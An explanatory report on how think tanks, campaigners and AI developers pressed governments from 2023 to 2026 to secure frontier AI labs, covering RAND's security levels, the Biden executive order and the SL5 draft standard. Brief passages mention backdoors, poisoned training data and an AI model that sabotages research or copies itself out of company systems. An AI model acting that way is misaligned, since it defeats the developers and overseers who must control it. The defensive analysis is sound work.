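# Advocacy for frontier AI lab security in government policy, 2023 to 2026

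## What lab security means and who asks governments for it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Lab security is their protection against theft and sabotage. It covers the models, the research behind them, staff access, and the buildings and computers where the work happens. Since 2023 a loose collection of think tanks, campaigners, researchers and company insiders has pressed governments to strengthen it. Their worry is only partly commercial, because a stolen model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could hurt people who have never dealt with the company.

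### What an attacker could take or damage

Most of the debate concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, an American research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report that supplied much of the field's later vocabulary. It reasoned that all the expensive inputs to a model go into producing its weights. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and anyone who wants to reproduce such a model from scratch needs comparable chips, data and methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which an attacker might be able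 to infer from the weights.

Once someone copies a model's weight file to a machine the developer does not control, nobody can recall it. While a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects the copy. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove the refusals the developer built in, and can give it to others. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked beyond recovery, citing reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. However, frontier weight files run to terabytes, so their theft is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document.

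Algorithmic insights are unpublished research methods that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train, and they are far less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, also uses the term for techniques that run a finished model more efficiently. An insight may fill tens of thousands of lines of code or a few sentences. Experts at the report's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

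Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains from such insights can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods would need about nine times the computing power to match its rival.

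Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so tampering with it is a bigger concern than theft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, point out that an attacker could poison the data so that the finished model misbehaves, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. They also want to protect a model's outputs, because a rival could use them for distillation, which means training another model on them to copy some of the original's abilities without taking its weights. A hostile state might also sabotage a competitor's research, since stopping it can be almost as valuable as stealing it.

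Many of these attacks could start inside the company. An insider threat is theft or sabotage by someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence work as the top danger to algorithmic insights. This includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants, as well as staff who say too much at a conference. Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company's systems.

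### The five security levels, and where developers stand

RAND researchers used a catalogue of attack methods and interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
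| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 is the level at which foreign intelligence services become a major threat, and the most capable countries can mount operations of that size more than 100 times a year. RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so, so even a developer that reached SL5 would have no guarantee of stopping most of the attacks that level is meant to address.

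No public measurement shows which security level the companies have reached, so outsiders estimate it. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force that produced the draft standard, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, rates OpenAI lower, at slightly above SL2. It also notes that Anthropic's own security standard does not cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. If that exception covers many employees, Anthropic's standard would fall short of RAND's SL3, which requires protection against insiders.

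These estimates are informed guesses, and companies may have defences that they sensibly keep secret, but none of the estimates places a leading developer securely at SL4. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the default path, the companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

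The known lapses point to more ordinary weaknesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and lists three incidents at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release. The company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. An unauthorised group also reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The list includes no theft of weights. But experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit openings such as misconfigurations and exposed credentials, so a company's position on the scale may be a poor guide to how serious its worst lapse will be.

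### The case for government action, and the case against

Advocates argue that developers, left to themselves, will spend too little on security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) give the reasoning in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of US policy options. Several companies are racing to build more capable systems. Strong security costs money and slows research, so a company that invests in it while its rivals do not risks falling behind, which gives each company a reason to wait. Published company policies offer limited reassurance because their thresholds and controls differ, and nothing compels a company to keep its policy once doing so hurts its business.

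Even without a race, much of the harm from a dangerous model's escape would fall on the public, so a company that counts only its own losses will buy less protection than the public would want. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this market-failure argument in its 2025 advice on the US AI Action Plan. The argument has precedents in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies that imposed security rules did so because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

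Even a developer willing to pay for strong security can't get everything it needs on its own. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published incidents will therefore underestimate its opponents, and only governments hold the missing evidence. Vetting staff is a similar problem. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier scheme of background checks, interviews and monitoring, which they consider the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance. They leave open whether it would be enough against one of the most capable states.

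The argument that developers underinvest in security supports a rule that binds every competitor at once. The argument that they lack intelligence and vetting powers supports government help, which a developer can welcome while opposing any rule.

Mitch and colleagues fairly present the arguments against strict security standards. Developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their property, and many have the money and expertise to do it. Large companies can absorb the costs of strict standards more easily than small ones, so the standards may keep new firms out of the market. They may also slow innovation at large companies, which would benefit competitors in countries such as China that face no similar rules. Few precedents show how a security failure at an AI company could seriously harm society, whereas regulators of nuclear or electric power know more clearly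 what they are trying to prevent.

It is easier to spare small firms the burden of security rules than to avoid slowing research. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of training compute, or whose requirements increase with compute, would exempt most small firms or ask little of them. But the highest security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe involve isolated facilities, bans on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. Their experts disagreed sharply over whether the benefit of such measures justified the disruption in a particular company, though most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and that it would be very costly.

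Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance but worst for the burden on industry, and they rate voluntary collaboration the opposite way. Under the mandatory regime they sketch, fines for the most serious failures would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million for each day a company leaves the problem unfixed, up to a cap set as a share of revenue. Whether that seems proportionate depends largely on how dangerous one expects the models to become, a question they leave open.

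### Who is asking

The advocates fall into four rough types, with a good deal of traffic between them.

- Think tanks supply most of the detailed proposals. RAND provides the technical groundwork, though its security reports describe what protection would take and stop short of demanding it. IFP published Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan for a national effort to reach the top of the scale by the lead author of RAND's weights report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo that asks the White House for technical standards for high-security data centres and a small pilot to test their cost.
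- Campaign groups, among them Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, take the case to Congress and federal agencies.
- Former staff bring claims about what they saw inside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, once of OpenAI, warned in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server" and that an adversary who steals it gets decades of work for nothing.
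- Developers lobby as well. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June 2026 as Anthropic's chief executive that companies building advanced models "must have strong security standards" for their weights and should work with government against major attackers. Their industry body has testified to a congressional subcommittee, as the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* records.

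The groups asking for lab security overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, helped pay for RAND's governance study, though RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. The developers' motives are also mixed, since a large company may sincerely fear theft while knowing that a costly standard would burden its smaller rivals more.

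### Five steps of government response

Suppose, for example, that advocates want frontier developers to require two people's approval before anyone copies a weight file. A government could respond in any of five ways, some more forceful than others.

1. Mention: a national strategy names the theft of weights as a danger and praises two-person approval. Developers need do nothing.
2. Voluntary commitment: at the government's invitation, developers pledge to adopt the practice. A company that quietly drops it risks embarrassment but breaks no law.
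3. Official guidance: a security agency publishes instructions for setting up two-person approval. Companies remain free to ignore them, although customers may start to ask why they do.
4. Duty to disclose: a law makes each developer state publicly whether it requires two approvals. A company may answer no and carry on, but it faces a penalty if it lies or stays silent.
5. Enforceable security requirement: a law obliges developers to require two approvals, and a regulator can inspect them and punish those that do not comply.

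The steps rank how firmly a government binds developers, not how much security results. A law could require only SL2, while voluntary guidance could describe SL4 in full. Government help is also hard to rank, because a classified briefing about a hacking group doesn't oblige a developer to do anything but might prevent a theft that a signed pledge would not.

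## The 2023 White House commitments and the Biden executive order

Lab security entered US policy over about six months in 2023. Witnesses urged Congress to address it in the spring and summer, and seven companies voluntarily pledged to work on it in July. In October, an executive order made developers tell the government how they protected their model weights but did not require any particular level of protection.

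### Early requests and the July pledge

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former official in the Biden White House, testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. His written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), made two proposals relevant to lab security. The first was for the Pentagon to put strong cybersecurity requirements into its contracts with AI developers, to prevent the theft of large models. This would bind only companies that sold to the Pentagon. The second was for the government to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Officials would learn from the reports who held models worth stealing, but no one would be required to guard them.

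In his spoken remarks, Matheny worried about AI-built cyberweapons and bioweapons, and thought the models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the head of the National Security Agency and the US ambassador for cyberspace also warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already given those companies cybersecurity briefings.

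On 21 July the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third commitment, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to spend money on cybersecurity and on "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The signatories would give only staff whose jobs required it access to the weights, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

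The pledge had large gaps. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so it did not cover the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies decided what counted as appropriately secure. They promised public reports on their new models' capabilities, limits and safety tests, but the reports did not have to cover security, so outsiders had no way to check it. On the five-step measure, the pledge was no more than a voluntary commitment, although the White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

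Four days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding security requirements. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, he argued that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they store their systems. He described the trained model as the last link in a supply chain that starts with chip-making equipment, and cybertheft as a form of unintended export. Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts suggested that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and he warned that bad actors could steal a model with that ability from a developer's servers.

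Amodei asked for the fifth step, an enforceable security requirement, but did not specify the standards or who would enforce them. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was still "moving to implement" the practices it had recommended to the government and other companies.

### What the order made developers report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks.

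Two of the required disclosures concerned lab security. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights of such models and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to describe how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats, so the order covered sabotage as well as theft. Another disclosure covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

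Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster running at exactly that capacity would take about 12 days to train a model that reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

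The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested in April. Section 4.2 required companies to describe their protections but set no minimum standard, so a developer that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server could comply by reporting that. The order also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to extend its guidance on secure software to dual-use models, which falls under the third step, official guidance.

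Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September the bureau, which also administers export controls, published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting.

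The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to judge whether American industry can support national defence, so the Commerce Department mostly justified its cybersecurity questions by military needs. It reasoned that the armed forces could not rely on a model that hostile actors could disable or manipulate, so officials needed to know which models were secure enough to build into defence products. The department mentioned theft only briefly, as something foreign adversaries or other groups might attempt.

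Commerce would have kept the answers confidential, so officials would have learned how a developer protected its weights, but customers and the public would not. The rule would therefore have reached the fourth step, a duty to disclose, only in a weaker form. It still drew objections. Omaar (2024) opposed using computing thresholds to decide who had to report, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

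### The dispute over RAND and its funders

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped write the order. The reporting set off an argument about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its richest backers prioritise preventing an AI catastrophe. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarised the main connections. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had worked together in the Biden White House. Matheny also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members can choose some of Anthropic's directors but have no financial stake in the company.

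Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, repeated the accusation in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz wrote that Politico had found that Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Cruz himself claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" Alstott had made to the Senate six weeks before Biden signed it. The letter was openly partisan, and much of it accused the administration of planning to censor speech through AI rules.

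The claim about Alstott's recommendations can be checked against the public texts. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he asked for mandatory security as well as reporting. The table compares the proposals on AI models and computing from RAND's two witnesses with section 4.2 of the executive order.

| Subject | What RAND's witnesses proposed | What the order did |
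|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Defense Production Act reporting (Matheny) | Used the same act for reporting |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations (Alstott) | Adopted the same figure |
| Security of models | Require responsible procedures against theft and leaks (Alstott) | Required a report on existing measures |
| Computing clusters | Report them and give them adequate cybersecurity (Alstott) | Required a report |
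| Dangerous models | Independent assessment, with the option of delaying release (Alstott) | Required companies to report their test results |
| Cloud customers | Identify anyone running a very large training job (Alstott) | Told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers |

Cruz's claim therefore fails on the proposals that matter most for lab security. The order took up RAND's subjects, its legal route and one conspicuous number, but it required information instead of the security RAND had called for. The legal route may explain part of the difference, since Commerce relied on a power to collect information. If RAND staff did draft the section, they did not get the requirement that Alstott had publicly asked for.

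The matching threshold is the best documentary sign of influence, because 10²⁶ is too specific to look like a coincidence. But it is unclear who borrowed from whom, since Alstott had recently worked at the White House and may have been repeating a figure officials were already discussing.

According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weights, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the RAND centre he directed had known about the order, and that their work had not affected its security rules. He pointed out that the July commitments had covered the protection of weights months before his report came out. He also objected to the suggestion of impropriety, saying that advising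 policymakers is "literally what we do".

Nevo is right that protecting weights was already White House policy by July. But the order resembles the RAND testimony in its reporting duty, computing threshold and use of the Defense Production Act, and the July commitments contained none of these. Nevo's denial also applies only to his own centre, not to Alstott, who ran a different one.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The gift came in the same month as the order and after both men had testified, so it is unlikely to have paid for their proposals, although RAND received other money from the foundation that year. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz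 was also an early investor in Anthropic.

VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, a follow-up from January 2024, described the movement's links to think tanks, agencies and congressional staff. It repeated an anonymous biosecurity researcher's description, first published in Politico, of "an epic infiltration". Cruz singled out the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship programme that places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, with Matheny on its board and funding from Open Philanthropy. Neither VentureBeat nor Cruz identified a fellow who had worked on the order's rules about model weights.

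The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to describe one such arrangement. It reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, and that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The records show how Buchanan was hired, and Matheny had left the White House more than a year before the order. The Examiner cautioned that such ties do not show that donors dictate anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

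Some critics questioned the threat itself. Nick Frosst of Cohere and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, two smaller developers, told VentureBeat that their companies kept their weights secret for business reasons. Frosst saw no existential threat in language models, and Shoham doubted that weights were "the key enabler of bad actors". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, rejected the idea that officials were being duped, because the department had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. The warnings from the National Security Agency and others in 2023 support him. RAND and its funders may well have shaped the measures the White House chose, but officials had their own reasons to worry about theft.

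Congress also showed some unease. In December 2023, the leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office publicised the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). One congressional concern at the time was a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

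### The memorandum and the revocation

The administration had earlier asked AI developers for information, and in its last months it arranged to give them some. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top priority for intelligence collection, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). Agencies were to give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. Companies cannot buy this kind of help, but the memorandum put no new duty on developers, so for them it ranks as a mention with government assistance.

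President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's directives. Commerce's draft rule had cited the Biden order as its mandate, so the revocation removed the instruction behind quarterly reporting, although an executive order could not change the Defense Production Act itself.

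The October memorandum seems to have fared better than the order. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct but still lists the *National Security Memorandum on AI* as enacted, though that label is weak evidence that agencies act on it. NIST's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The July 2023 pledge, which developers had echoed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, did not depend on the order. The companies had meant it to last until regulations covered the same issues, and no federal regulation did so in January 2025.

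## RAND's security levels and the attempt to make them a standard

The Biden order would have let officials learn how each developer guarded its weights, but it gave them no criteria for judging whether the protection was good enough. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) provided such criteria in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, but they warned that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". Since then, RAND researchers have studied how a government could enforce security rules on AI developers, and a non-profit group has drafted a standard for SL5.

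### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, four more had worked at one, and six were national security officials. Those who agreed to be named include Anne Neuberger, the White House adviser, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic. Company staff know best where their own security is weak, but they also have an interest in how adequate security is defined.

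Besides defining the five classes of attacker, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre by military force. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it successfully, if most experts who discussed it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. They left out methods that seldom help a thief, such as poisoning training data, so the scale measures protection against theft and is of little use to a government for judging protection against sabotage.

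Next, the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. A defence against a method first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion.

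The scores show why a developer can't reach a higher security level just by strengthening the defences it already has. RAND counts eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Planting a spy as a job applicant, for instance, scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against it.

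RAND urgently recommended that developers move every copy of the weights onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and make it harder to copy the weights by misusing the software that handles them. Its urgent recommendations also included insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence, and outside testers skilled enough to imitate real attackers. The most difficult measure was confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while a chip is using them. RAND found that developers had not yet fully adopted these measures, but thought they could adopt most of them within about a year.

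### Bribery, from SL1 to SL5

Bribery illustrates how the levels work. Nevo and colleagues give it a score of 1 for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 4 for crime syndicates, insiders and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. The SL1 and SL2 defences therefore include little protection against it, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2.

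At SL3, the developer regularly screens staff who have access to the weights, once every six months, and stops them from reading the weights directly. Researchers might work through approved software that returns only the model's answers, or run their own code on a machine that limits how much data can leave. In RAND's example, at most 50 researcher accounts each get a quota of one gigabyte a month. A bribed researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need 83 years.

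That figure overstates the protection, because a compressed or partial copy of the file can still work well. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the full size. One researcher could then take it in about eight years, but 50 compromised accounts could take it in two months, so the limit on accounts matters as much as the quota.

At SL4, a foreign intelligence service may be bribing employees, and RAND no longer trusts software to limit how much data leaves the protected machines. Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, restricts the total to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Even two employees together cannot physically reach those machines without further approval. Changes to the code that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours, giving colleagues time to notice malicious ones. People with direct access go through a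 reliability programme comparable to the one for American nuclear weapons personnel.

SL5 severely limits what a corrupt employee could sell. Nobody works on the system alone, and the weights sit either on a network isolated from the outside world or inside a tamperproof device that can run the model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI, although similar ones already protect cryptographic keys. The developer also gives bodyguards and counterintelligence support to senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material, because people who refuse bribes may still give in to threats.

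The underlying requirement is for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

### How far anyone can measure a level

Each level has a goal, which is to stop a given class of attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND thinks are needed to meet that goal. An auditor can check whether a lab has those measures in place. It is much harder to judge whether they would stop the attacker, and the experts disagree about the most important cases.

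They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, which would make much of the spending on SL4 and SL5 wasteful. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case no company could provide the protection SL5 is meant to offer. RAND's benchmarks lie between these views. The dispute is hard to settle with outside evidence because most advanced state attacks never become public.

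From SL3 upwards, RAND wants developers to hire elite testers, give them the system's code and an employee's credentials, and have them attack each layer separately. If one layer fails, the whole system fails. A good team can show that a developer has not reached a level, but at SL5 it cannot show with much confidence that the developer has, because the real attacker would have far more people and time. A regulator could therefore enforce the SL5 benchmark but could never be sure that doing so had achieved the goal.

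RAND's later work is just as cautious. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors and five parallel levels. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It estimates what protection a company would need against a chosen attacker, but leaves open who should choose the attacker.

### Four ways to govern lab security

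Mitch and colleagues took up the question of who should set and enforce the rules. They interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry in early 2025, and studied how other American industries enforce security. They count seven comparison regimes, although their list has eight entries:

- chemical plants
- the electricity grid
- nuclear power stations
- contractors that hold classified information
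- defence contractors that hold other sensitive information
- cloud services for federal agencies
- health records
- payment card data

The payment card industry oversees its own rules, industry and government share responsibility for the grid, and government runs the rest.

These regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance or real penalties. The researchers don't recommend copying any of them, because each also reflects the political bargains of its time. They used the lessons to sketch four approaches for AI, which they rated as follows.

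| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department approves security plans, inspects developers and tests their defences | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside assessment before federal agencies can use their systems | Medium | Medium | Medium |
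| Industry certification | A consortium sets the rules, certifies developers and publishes a register of those that pass | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government helps with standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Certification scores better than voluntary collaboration on security and compliance, with the same low burden, but the ratings don't reflect that collaboration gives developers things no industry body can supply, such as classified intelligence about attackers. Collaboration is a poor substitute for rules, but a government could usefully combine it with any of the other three approaches.

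Authorisation for federal use has the same weakness as Matheny's 2023 proposal for Pentagon contracts, because a developer can avoid the rules by not selling to the government. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could drive some developers away. Losing them would matter a great deal if the aim is to stop the theft of dangerous models, since a company without federal customers may hold one, but perhaps not much if the aim is to protect government data.

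Only government-enforced standards reach the fifth step, an enforceable security requirement for every high-risk developer. They are also the approach most likely to produce defences against state attackers. Mitch and colleagues did not write the detailed controls, which they expected to emerge as the field matured, so if Congress had passed their law in 2025, there would have been no detailed rules to enforce.

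### The push for SL5

RAND's 2024 report covered only what developers should do for themselves, but it began to make a case for government help. RAND estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years to develop and deploy, and doubted that anyone would do this work unless someone asked for it. It also thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. RAND advised only an early start, but Nevo took its reasoning further with his plan for a national sprint to SL5.

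The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit formed in March 2025, is doing some of the technical work without waiting for such an effort. Its roughly 100 participants include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it.

Its draft standard is dated March 2026 and appeared on a public research archive in May. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow, so a company can see what SL5 would require beyond its existing practice. This first version focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and getting chipmakers to change their designs.

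RAND had concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected system against the most capable states. The draft avoids this problem by keeping the protected network off the internet. It is meant mainly for companies whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. The group argues that such a company may earn more by using its best models to speed up internal research than by serving customers with them, so isolating them would cost less than isolating a public chatbot.

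Within this network, the most sensitive weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Physical limits on bandwidth slow data leaving an enclave, so a thief who defeated every other defence would still struggle to remove the weights. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. The buildings follow many of the rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against the faint signals that computers emit.

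Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip designs don't defend against an attacker with physical access to the hardware. They also want developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, but admit that current methods fail against sophisticated adversaries. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a capable state.

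Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager would accredit each facility. That may be reasonable for a company that adopts the standard voluntarily, but a government that wanted to make it binding would need outside inspectors of the kind Mitch and colleagues propose.

### Whether SL5 is feasible, and what it costs

RAND's statements on whether SL5 is feasible seem to contradict each other. In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for an SL5 facility that developers could build "today using proven technologies".

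The difference lies mostly in how much the facility has to do. The 2026 design runs finished models but does not train them. It divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with devices that let data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended. Every component has as few features as possible, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit. Users must accept limited connections, unchanging software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use.

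The Task Force's draft covers training and research on an isolated network, and RAND's data centre covers a finished model with a narrow set of users. Neither shows how to give SL5 protection to a model that millions of people use over the internet. A developer could keep its most dangerous model internal and sell weaker ones, but it would give up revenue that its rivals might take. SL5 therefore looks feasible in theory for some uses of a model, but unproven for widespread use over the internet, which most developers rely on for revenue.

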